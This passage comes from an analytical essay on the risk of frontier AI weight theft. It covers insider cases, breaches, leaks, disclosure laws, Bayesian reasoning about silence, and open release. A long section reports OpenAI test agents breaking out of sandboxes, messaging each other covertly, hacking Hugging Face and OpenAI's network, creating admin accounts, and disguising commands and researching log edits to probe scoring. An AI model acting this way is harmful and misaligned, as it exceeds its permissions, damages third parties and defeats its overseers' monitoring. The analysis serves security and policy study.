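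Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google still took a year and a half to notice it, which suggests that a more capable thief could go undetected for longer.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. In October the US sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against the conviction, according to MLex's *Former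 Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

If a foreign state offered an employee millions of dollars for a model, a prison sentence of less than a year probably wouldn't deter them, but they would risk a much longer one than Ding received. Each count of economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, and a payment from a foreign government would be the kind of evidence that prosecutors lacked against Ding.

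### xAI and Xuechen Li

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, who had helped develop and train its Grok models. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li's job gave him access to components from every part of the company's technology. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned.

The complaint alleges that Li sold about $7 million of his xAI shares that summer. It also alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July, the day the last payment arrived. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files first, and deleted his browser history and system logs afterwards. He resigned three days later, and on 1 August he signed a statement that he had returned everything.

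xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent data theft. The software had recorded evidence of the copying, but it hadn't stopped it, and by the time anyone looked, Li had left the company.

Whether a 17-day delay is short enough to save a model depends on the limits on outgoing data. At 50 gigabytes a day, a thief would take 850 gigabytes in that time, less than a tenth of a ten-terabyte model. At 1,000 gigabytes a day, the thief would have the whole model in 10 days.

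xAI discovered that Li had copied its files, but that didn't give it control of the copy. In meetings on 14 and 15 August, with a lawyer present, Li admitted taking files and hiding what he had done, and gave xAI a handwritten statement. But he had changed the password to the most important account on the day xAI contacted him, and his lawyer later told xAI that Li couldn't remember it. xAI's investigators also found accounts that Li hadn't mentioned. When the company sued on 28 August, it still couldn't check everything he had taken.

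xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets, but its account of the theft doesn't mention Li taking any. It refers instead to "cutting-edge AI technologies". NTD's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Chinese Engineer, Who Joined Competitor OpenAI, for Theft* quotes xAI's owner, Elon Musk, as writing that Li had uploaded the "entire codebase". If so, the files could have helped someone run a stolen Grok model.

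The complaint gives only xAI's side of the dispute, but a court did issue a temporary restraining order. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the court found in that order that xAI was likely to succeed in its trade-secret claim against Li.

xAI had less success when it blamed his new employer. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) describes a separate suit that accused OpenAI of recruiting Li, another engineer called Jimmy Fraiture, and at least six others to obtain xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it twice. The second time, in June 2026, Lin ruled that asking a new employee about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. The suits therefore provide some evidence that employees take secrets with them when they leave, but little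 evidence that a rival American company organises such thefts.

Li allegedly moved files three days before he resigned, and Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google. A company can watch departing employees more closely, but that may miss a spy who stays in order to steal the next model too.

### Hackers from outside

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024, citing people familiar with the incident, that the hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but didn't inform the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and the hacker had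 taken no information about customers or partners.

The public learned about the breach about 15 months after OpenAI's employees did, and only because insiders talked to a newspaper. The second reason for keeping quiet, that no customer data was exposed, is the more worrying one. The theft of a model's weights wouldn't necessarily expose customer data either, so a company that applied the same test might not announce it.

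Microsoft disclosed an intrusion into its email a week after detecting it. In late November 2023 the Russian group Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old test account, then used that account's permissions to read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion about seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024. When it disclosed the intrusion, it had seen no evidence that the hackers had reached its source code or AI systems. By March it had found that they were using information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source-code repositories and internal systems.

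Microsoft mattered as a target partly because it ran OpenAI's models in its data centres. Midnight Blizzard, a state group, got into a company with a very large security budget through one forgotten account, though the intrusion doesn't show that it could have copied the models. The March update also shows that a victim's first statement may not be final.

Other attackers have breached AI companies' suppliers. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for leading AI companies, confirmed a breach in March 2026. The attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, a free software tool that thousands of companies use to connect their programs to AI models. Meta paused its work with Mercor. A supplier like Mercor may know a lot about how its customers train their models, though it doesn't need their weights.

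A similar attack on a shared programming library called Axios (unrelated to the news site) affected OpenAI in 2026. Traders Union's *OpenAI finds no user data breach after Axios security incident* reports that OpenAI found that nobody had accessed user data, compromised its systems or altered its software. This is some evidence that a developer can withstand a supplier's breach, though it comes from OpenAI's own investigation.

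### Leaked weights and leaked code

Meta's LLaMA is the clearest case of a leading developer losing control of its weights. In February 2023 Meta announced the model and offered copies to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a link that let anyone download it. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, small enough to share easily. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it couldn't recall the copies.

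In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The leaked files were a compressed version that Mistral had watermarked so that it could recognise the copy.

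Both companies had given outsiders copies of their weights. A developer that only sells access over the internet avoids most of this risk, although its cloud provider's staff may still be able to reach the files. The leaks were discovered almost immediately because the people responsible published the files.

In March 2026, a public release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, accidentally included a file that let anyone reconstruct about half a million lines of the product's source code. Outsiders noticed the same day. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and denied that there had been a security breach. The leak didn't expose model weights, because Claude Code runs on a user's own computer and sends requests to a model on remote servers. Still, nobody had to attack Anthropic to get the code, and a similar mistake with a storage folder could expose something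 more valuable.

Criminals may also target AI models outside the frontier. An extortion group claims to have published models belonging to the drug company Novo Nordisk. If the claim is true, extortionists consider a company's models worth threatening to release. The theft would be weak evidence that they could take several terabytes from a frontier developer, since a drug company's models can be far smaller and may be stored with its other research files.

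### Two reports of access to Mythos

Neither of the 2026 reports about outsiders using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview involved its weights. In April, members of a forum got in through a vendor's systems. AI Pulse's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026) describes a Discord group, presumably the same people, that used Mythos for two weeks before losing access.

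Outsiders used a restricted model for two weeks, which is a long time, but to steal its weights they would have needed to take over the servers that ran it.

The other report is much less certain. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos and its more heavily safeguarded public version, Fable 5, to American citizens. Anthropic instead withdrew both models from everyone. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The report relied on one unnamed person and didn't identify the group or explain how it had gained access or how the White House had found out.

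In public, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a different explanation. He wrote that the government had acted after learning of a way to remove Fable 5's safeguards, a problem that Anthropic had refused to fix. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos during their discussions of the problem.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the chance that a China-linked organisation had gained meaningful access to Mythos at roughly 20%. It was nearly certain that the South Korean company SK Telecom had used the model through Anthropic's programme for selected companies, but doubted that SK Telecom counted as China-linked. Even if a China-linked organisation did gain access, it would have used the model but not necessarily obtained its weights, so the case adds almost nothing to an estimate of weight theft.

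### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented of these cases. OpenAI published a long technical report and let outside researchers read the reasoning of the AI agents responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well the company's models could hack. OpenAI ran the models as agents inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with some safeguards switched off. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other, but they could download software through Artifactory, a third-party package manager that OpenAI ran on its own systems.

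Agents used Artifactory to leave messages for each other and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Most had been stuck on hacking exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they looked for ways to cheat.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day agents uploaded datasets designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and run the agents' commands. According to OpenAI, the agents eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

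For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the exercises were scored, because the agents wrongly believed the scorer would reject a correct answer obtained by cheating.

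Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, with help from AI that sorted through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the attacker had reached internal datasets and credentials. At that point the company had found no sign of tampering with public models and didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines.

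On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet realise that its own agents were the intruders. A security alert about other activity led it to start investigating on 19 July, and the next day it found that credentials its agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

There had been several chances to stop the agents earlier:

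- In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who later led the security response didn't know how significant this was.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and decided not to stop the run.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline and blocked the known flaws.
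- On 7 July the tests resumed, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

The first unauthorised internet access through Artifactory was on 26 May, nearly eight weeks before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI wasn't running its tool for monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests. It later found that the tool would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

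Unlike Google, which failed to notice Ding, OpenAI had evidence of the activity but didn't recognise how serious it was. Better monitoring helps only if somebody has the authority to stop a run and understands why it matters.

### What the agents reached inside OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, some of them used a publicly known flaw in Linux to take control of the machine running their sandbox, then moved to other machines. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different unreleased model found pieces of a signing key that earlier agents had left behind, and used the key to make themselves administrator credentials.

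The models gained full control of a research cluster, a group of machines that ran the virtual computers for OpenAI's tests. They also obtained access tokens linked to the services that stored OpenAI's cloud secrets and managed access to its cloud systems. In response, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

OpenAI didn't say in its August summary whether the agents reached any model weights, or could have. It did report that the incident didn't affect customer data or how its products worked. Wijk and colleagues couldn't settle the question about weights either, because their investigation didn't cover the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure.

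Administrator control of a test cluster doesn't automatically open the storage where a company keeps its models. The tokens may have come closer to doing so, but that depends on what they allowed the agents to read, which OpenAI hasn't made public. The reasonable conclusion is that the agents got far enough into OpenAI to make the question worth asking, but that there is no evidence they copied any weights. (Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of confirmation by the end of 2026 at 7%.)

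In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that after the attack it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of it, and had restricted researchers' access to the model. According to the technical report, OpenAI locked down the weights of that model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July found another version still running. OpenAI moved the files into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations.

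These steps were meant to keep a dangerous model out of use. They suggest that the files were easier to reach than necessary before the incident, but they don't imply that anybody had taken the model. The version discovered on 29 July points to a weakness in any defence that relies on limiting access, because a company must know where all its copies are to protect them.

The agents had little reason to steal weights, since a copy of a model wouldn't have helped them pass their exercises. A human intruder with the same administrator access might have gone straight to the model files. So the incident is much better evidence of how far an attacker could get into a frontier developer's network than of what an attacker would do there.

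The incident also bears on how well limits on outgoing data would work. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, but the agent then went through Artifactory, which was allowed to connect. One of the files that agents took from outside companies was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model. Moving a whole model through the same channel would have produced far more traffic, and a limit on total outgoing data could have stopped the transfer even if nobody had known about the flaw.

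A similar intruder might be harder to detect next time. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to edit or delete the records of their own actions, and had disguised some commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. The disguises were small in scale, but an attacker who can alter the logs could undermine the kind of review that exposed Li's copying.

### What each case supports

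These cases are good evidence that insiders and suppliers are workable routes into AI companies, and that a theft can go unnoticed for weeks or months. They aren't enough to estimate a yearly rate of weight theft, because most don't involve weights and the list includes only incidents that became public.

| Case | What outsiders or departing staff obtained | Time before discovery | Weights involved? | What the case supports |
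|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Documents on chips and supercomputer software | About 19 months | No | An unsophisticated insider can go unnoticed for a long time |
| Li at xAI, 2025 (alleged) | Confidential files, possibly including the codebase | 17 days | Not in xAI's account of the theft | Monitoring can record a theft without stopping it |
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Discussions of AI technology | Not public | No | A company may keep a breach quiet |
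| Microsoft's email, 2023–24 | Emails, then some source code | About seven weeks | No evidence of it | State hackers can get into a company that hosts frontier models |
| Mercor, 2026 | Data held by a supplier | Not public | None reported | Suppliers and shared software are workable routes |
| Axios library, 2026 | Nothing from OpenAI, by its own account | Not public | No | A supplier's breach doesn't always reach the developer |
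| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | The complete weights | Public at once | Yes | Sharing copies with many people can lead to a leak |
| Mistral's Miqu, 2024 | A compressed copy of an old model | Days after the upload | Yes | A customer's employee can leak weights |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code | Less than a day | No | A packaging mistake can expose secrets without an attack |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Use of the model | About two weeks | No | A vendor's systems can let outsiders reach a restricted model |
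| Mythos, June 2026 | Possibly use of the model | Unknown | No | Very little, since the report relies on one unnamed source |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Private data, code and credentials | Days | None reported | AI agents can carry out a break-in without human direction |
| OpenAI's own network, July 2026 | Control of a research cluster | Days for the last phase; nearly eight weeks from the first internet access | OpenAI's summary doesn't specify | An attacker can get deep into a frontier developer's systems |
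| Novo Nordisk | AI models, according to an extortion group | Unknown | Claimed, but not frontier weights | Extortionists may see models as worth stealing |

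## What the lack of a confirmed theft shows

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. Sceptics can reasonably cite this as evidence that theft is unlikely, since several companies have held valuable weights for years. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how likely it is that a theft would have become public.

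### Whether the finding still holds

As of early December 2026, there still appears to be no confirmed theft of frontier model weights. The year's best-known incidents weren't confirmed weight thefts. Outsiders used Anthropic's Mythos without obtaining its files, and OpenAI's agents took data and credentials from Hugging Face. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the campaigns US agencies blamed on six Chinese companies were distillation.

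In one recent case, it is less clear whether model weights were stolen. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) reported two attacks on Fireworks, which supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and used it to reach datasets and "other AI-related data". That could include model weights, although Greig doesn't mention any. Bengio and colleagues' sentence covers any model, so a confirmed theft from a company like Fireworks would make it out of date, but we would learn much less from such a theft about the chance of one from OpenAI or Google.

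The finding that no theft has been confirmed is narrower than it may sound, because it doesn't cover leaks. Bengio and colleagues treat theft and leakage as separate ways for closed weights to get out. People with lawful access leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024, so neither case counts as a theft.

### What four quiet years can rule out

Suppose that five developers each held frontier weights for four years. This gives 20 developer-years with no confirmed theft. (Five and four are round numbers for illustration, and the exact count would depend on who qualifies as a frontier developer.)

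Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for events that haven't happened yet. If confirmed thefts occur at a rate of r per developer-year, the chance of seeing none in 20 developer-years is e^(−20r). This falls to 5% when 20r is about 3, so the 95% upper bound is

3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 confirmed thefts per developer-year

If the rate of confirmed thefts had been above 0.15 per developer per year, there would have been a better than 95% chance of at least one. For all five developers together, 0.15 each comes to one confirmed theft every 16 months. The lack of a confirmed theft is good evidence against a higher rate, but it is consistent with any lower rate, including zero.

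The bound also depends on which developers and incidents are counted. If the five developers include Meta and the LLaMA leak counts as a theft, the same method gives an upper bound of about 0.24.

The upper bound on actual thefts is higher, because some may be secret. If only a quarter of thefts are confirmed, the bound rises to 0.15 ÷ 0.25, or 0.6 per developer-year, which is 12 thefts in 20 developer-years. Even most pessimists would guess far fewer, but at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of no confirmed theft.

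Both bounds assume that thefts become public immediately. If confirmation always took two years, the last two years would provide no evidence, leaving only 10 developer-years of it. The bounds would then double, to 0.3 for thefts that eventually become public and 1.2 for all thefts. The calculation also treats the developers as independent, although they share suppliers and software.

Four years without a confirmed theft is only weak evidence against the pessimists' actual forecasts. The November 2024 poll of security professionals implied a chance of roughly 13% a year or more that weights would be stolen somewhere in the industry. At 13% a year, the chance of no theft in the last four years would have been 57%. If only a quarter of thefts become public, the chance of no confirmed theft would have been about 88%.

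### Updating a belief that a theft has happened

Bayes' rule shows how far silence should change a person's mind. Let p be the probability they gave to a past theft before considering the silence, and d the chance that such a theft would be public by now. Then

P(theft, given silence) = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Someone who starts with a 50% probability that a theft has happened, and thinks a theft would have had a 25% chance of coming to light, would lower that probability to about 43%. The lack of a confirmed theft was certain if there was no theft and 75% likely if there was one, so the new probability is 0.375 ÷ 0.875.

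The table gives the result for other illustrative starting points.

| Chance that a theft would be public by now | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 25% | 16% | 43% | 75% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

Unless the chance that a theft would be disclosed is high, people who disagreed before considering the lack of a confirmed theft will still disagree afterwards. Jeffrey Ladish said in 2024 that he expected a theft had already happened. He could accept this arithmetic and still put the probability above 50%, provided his initial estimate was a little higher.

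Readers can easily count the lack of a confirmed theft twice. Someone who follows AI news and puts the probability at 50% today already knows that no company has announced a theft, so they shouldn't lower the figure to 43% for that reason. The update applies only to a probability based on other things, such as the developers' security and the number of states that might try.

The lack of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence against many thefts than against one. If four thefts had occurred, each with an independent 25% chance of becoming public, the chance that all four would still be secret is 32%. Someone who initially thought four thefts and no thefts were equally likely should therefore lower their probability of four thefts from 50% to 24%. But if one careful spy service carried out all four, all four would probably stay secret, and the drop should be smaller.

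The lack of a confirmed theft is also stronger evidence against some kinds of theft than others. An extortion group has to tell the company what it has taken, and may publish the files if the company refuses to pay. Banerjee also considers activists who might steal a model to publish it, because they believe AI should be open to everyone. Either kind of theft would probably become public, unless a company quietly paid the ransom. If a reader initially thought there was a 20% chance that such a theft had happened, and a 90% chance that it would have come to light if it had, the lack of a confirmed case should lower the 20% to about 2%. It does little to change the probability of a theft by a foreign intelligence agency, which is what most pessimists expect.

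### From an announcement to a theft

The same reasoning turns a forecast of an announcement into a forecast of theft. In May 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 41% chance that one of four companies would announce a theft before 2027. If companies announce half of all such thefts in time, the chance of a theft is

0.41 ÷ 0.5 = 82%

If only a quarter of thefts are announced in time, the implied chance of a theft is 164%, which is impossible, so someone who believes that share can't consistently put the chance of an announcement above 25%. Anyone who accepts the 41% must think that at least 41% of thefts would be announced by the deadline, and if exactly 41% were, a theft would be certain.

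The more sceptical of the two automated traders estimated an 18% chance that a company would announce a theft. That implies a 36% chance of theft if companies announce half of thefts in time, and 72% if they announce a quarter.

When a market is small, doubting the price is a better response than concluding that a theft is very likely. The conversion is most useful for checking whether someone's opinions are consistent, because it can't show which of them is wrong.

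### Why a theft might never be confirmed

Everything so far depends on the probability that a theft would be disclosed, which no one has measured for model weights. To confirm a theft publicly, a company would have to notice the intrusion, establish that the intruder took the weights, and decide to announce it. If the chances of those steps were 60%, 70% and 60%, the chance of a public confirmation would be about 25%. These figures are also invented, but they show how a fairly competent and honest company could still leave most thefts unannounced.

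Monitoring doesn't guarantee prompt discovery. Google took 19 months to notice Linwei Ding's copying. A thief who carries the files out on a drive or edits the logs may leave little evidence.

It can also be hard to tell what an intruder took. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done inside its own network. An investigation of a suspected weight theft might find evidence that someone reached the files but no proof that they copied them all. The company could then truthfully announce that it had found no evidence of theft. But outside investigators make a confirmed theft harder to hide, because more people know about it.

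A government might be the first to learn of a theft. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers lack the access to classified threat intelligence that governments have. For example, American spies might intercept the thief's messages. They could warn the company privately, but a public statement might reveal how they knew.

A foreign intelligence agency also has diplomatic and practical reasons to stay silent. Banerjee thinks companies might tighten their security so much after a known theft that the thief gets only "one chance". But he wouldn't be surprised if the thief got many, because security is hard. Either way, an agency that keeps quiet may be able to steal the next model as well.

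Assuming that one in four state thefts becomes public may therefore be too generous. RAND's experts knew of many state attacks that had stayed secret, though their cases may be unrepresentative because government specialists learn about secret attacks through their work. But if only one theft in ten came to light, the rule-of-three bound would be 1.5 thefts per developer-year, and four years without a confirmed theft would be almost no evidence about how often states steal weights.

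Companies do sometimes disclose attacks quickly. Hugging Face announced the July break-in the same week it detected it. Fireworks published a notice about its October attack and told the customers whose accounts were affected. But both companies had reason to believe that outsiders' data might be at risk, and warned customers can talk to reporters. If only weights were stolen, the company might have no customers to warn.

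### What companies have to report

Reporting laws could make the lack of a confirmed theft stronger evidence that none has happened, but the main American ones don't cover thefts that cause no physical harm. California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Exfiltration of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If spies copied a model and used it for espionage without hurting anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under this part of the law.

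If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But this deadline applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so it doesn't seem to cover a theft that is dangerous but hasn't yet injured anyone.

Critical safety incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer might therefore have to report a model that used such deception to copy out its own weights, even if nobody was injured. Theft of the same files by a human spy would not qualify without an injury.

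Even a reported theft might stay out of the news. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public-records law, although officials may share them with the federal government and state lawmakers. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary, but it has to anonymize the reports and combine them. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and details of a weight theft could easily compromise all four.

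The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A company that knew about a theft and publicly denied it might break this rule, but it could still say nothing.

The Hugging Face break-in showed how narrow these definitions are. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 hadn't covered the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the incident, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

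An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to report certain events that raised the risk of critical harm, including the unauthorised disclosure of a model's weights, according to Alston Privacy. The final version covers exfiltration of weights only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that deals with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

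The European Union comes much closer to requiring a report of any serious weight theft. Companies can choose to meet their obligations under the AI Act by following the EU's code of practice, and Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory has five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". It must report the breach even if nobody was hurt, and even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model contributed.

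The duty arguably doesn't cover theft by a human, because it applies when the "involvement" of a company's model led to the breach, and a model that someone copies isn't involved in the theft in that sense. But the brackets around "self-" suggest that the drafters meant to include both human theft and a model exfiltrating itself, and by its own terms, the chapter is to be interpreted in light of its purpose. A company that relied on this wording to avoid reporting a theft would be taking a risk.

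The company sends these reports to the European AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It has to update them at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. But the AI Office handles the information under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, and the code's section on serious incidents doesn't require the company to tell the public.

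The European rules should make it more likely that officials learn of a theft that the company has discovered. They raise the chance of public confirmation by less, and mainly by increasing the number of people who know and might talk to a journalist, as insiders did after the 2023 breach at OpenAI. Neither the European nor the American rules help with a theft that no one notices, since the deadlines start only when the company finds out.

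### Whether using the model would expose the thief

The best reply to all this is that a thief has to use the model to benefit from it, and using it could expose the theft. Banerjee proposes planting a secret trigger in the model, such as a passphrase that produces a particular response. If a suspicious model gave that response to the passphrase, the developer would have strong evidence that it was a copy.

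The passphrase would help because resemblance alone is no longer good evidence of theft. When Chinese companies train their models on millions of Claude's answers, those models may sound like Claude even if nobody has stolen any weights. A company that distils a model would probably not copy the response to a passphrase that it never typed. But a thief who suspected that the developer had planted a passphrase would have good reason to try to weaken the response with further training, and might succeed.

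The test also requires access to the stolen copy, and an intelligence agency that ran the model on its own machines would not provide it. The agency's victims might see malware or phishing emails that the model produced, but another model or a skilled person could have written them.

A thief who uses the weights privately could still be exposed eventually by a defector, a careless contractor or another country's spies. If the chance of exposure is 10% a year, a theft would have a 10% chance of being public after one year and a 34% chance after four. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that a theft had happened, and has seen no sign of one since, should lower that to 47% for a theft one year ago and 40% for a theft four years ago.

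The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore stronger evidence that no older models were stolen than that no recent ones were. This makes it less useful for predicting future thefts, because older models were less useful for hacking and research, so states had less reason to steal them.

### Why past rates may not carry over

Most of the 20 developer-years come from a time when stealing a model was less attractive, because a thief in 2023 would have obtained only a good chatbot. Even an intelligence agency that could easily have stolen the earlier models may have chosen not to.

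If only the most recent year resembles the years ahead, the relevant record is five developer-years, not 20. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.6 confirmed thefts per developer-year. If a quarter of thefts are confirmed, the upper bound on actual thefts is 2.4 per developer-year, which is too high to be useful in a forecast.

Early years without a theft can also be misleading if the risk is rising. If each of five developers had a 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% chance of losing its weights in the four successive years, and their risks were independent, there would be a 46% chance of no theft at all, even counting secret ones. If the yearly chance then doubled to 16%, the chance of at least one theft in the fifth year alone would be 58%. A forecaster who used the four-year average of 3.75% per developer would estimate that chance at 17%.

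The risk could instead fall as companies improve their security. Bengio and colleagues expect that some improvements could be made fairly quickly with coordinated effort, but that others would take years, such as securing buildings and the supply of hardware. Those slower improvements are among the most important defences against states, so the risk from criminals could fall well before the risk from states.

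## How a theft probability bears on open release

One argument for publishing a model's weights is that if someone is likely to steal them anyway, publishing them adds little risk and lets everyone else share the benefits.

The argument for open release is most convincing when it is about a single powerful state. If China is the user people fear most, and will probably copy the best American models whatever the companies do, then keeping the weights closed denies them to universities, small businesses and the people who defend computer networks, but probably not to China. If the theft stays secret, those defenders don't know that China has the model. Publishing the weights would give defenders the same model as the attacker, and China would gain nothing it didn't already have.

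### Who has made the argument

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model can fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies would struggle to prevent theft. He expected that if models were closed, a few big companies and those adversaries would have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out. Meta was publishing its own leading models at the time, so Zuckerberg was also defending his company's strategy.

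Theft was not the main issue in the dispute over open-weight models in the summer of 2026. In response to a possible White House ban on Chinese open models, a group of companies published a letter defending open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed it, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined later, as Zvi recounted in *AI #179 Part 2*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei didn't sign. He replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, but wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputed the signatories' claim that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers. If Amodei is right about that, Zuckerberg's argument is weaker, because Zuckerberg counts access for defenders among the main benefits of publishing.

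Zvi answered a related claim, that powerful open models are coming whatever any one developer does. He expected open models to match Anthropic's Mythos within about a year, and thought people would then have to fix enough software flaws in time or live with the damage. He told anyone who considers this inevitable to "get ready for what happens next". He thought governments would respond to widely available dangerous models with mass surveillance or worse, so holding the weights back would leave people freer. This argument is about published models, so it doesn't directly answer Zuckerberg, because a state that steals a model can keep it to itself.

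Dave Kasten, whom Zvi quotes, made an argument more relevant to theft. He argued that the US national security establishment would never let every private individual pose the kind of threat that states pose. Even if a government has to tolerate a rival state having a dangerous model, as it tolerates that state's other weapons, it may still have good reason to keep the model from everyone else.

### Where the idea of marginal risk comes from

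People need to agree on what to compare open release with before they can settle whether it adds much danger. The added danger is usually called marginal risk. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an earlier policy brief asked people to judge open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies".

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into a method with six steps:

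1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence of the extra risk that open models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. They tentatively judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws automatically, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had already caused that harm on a large scale.

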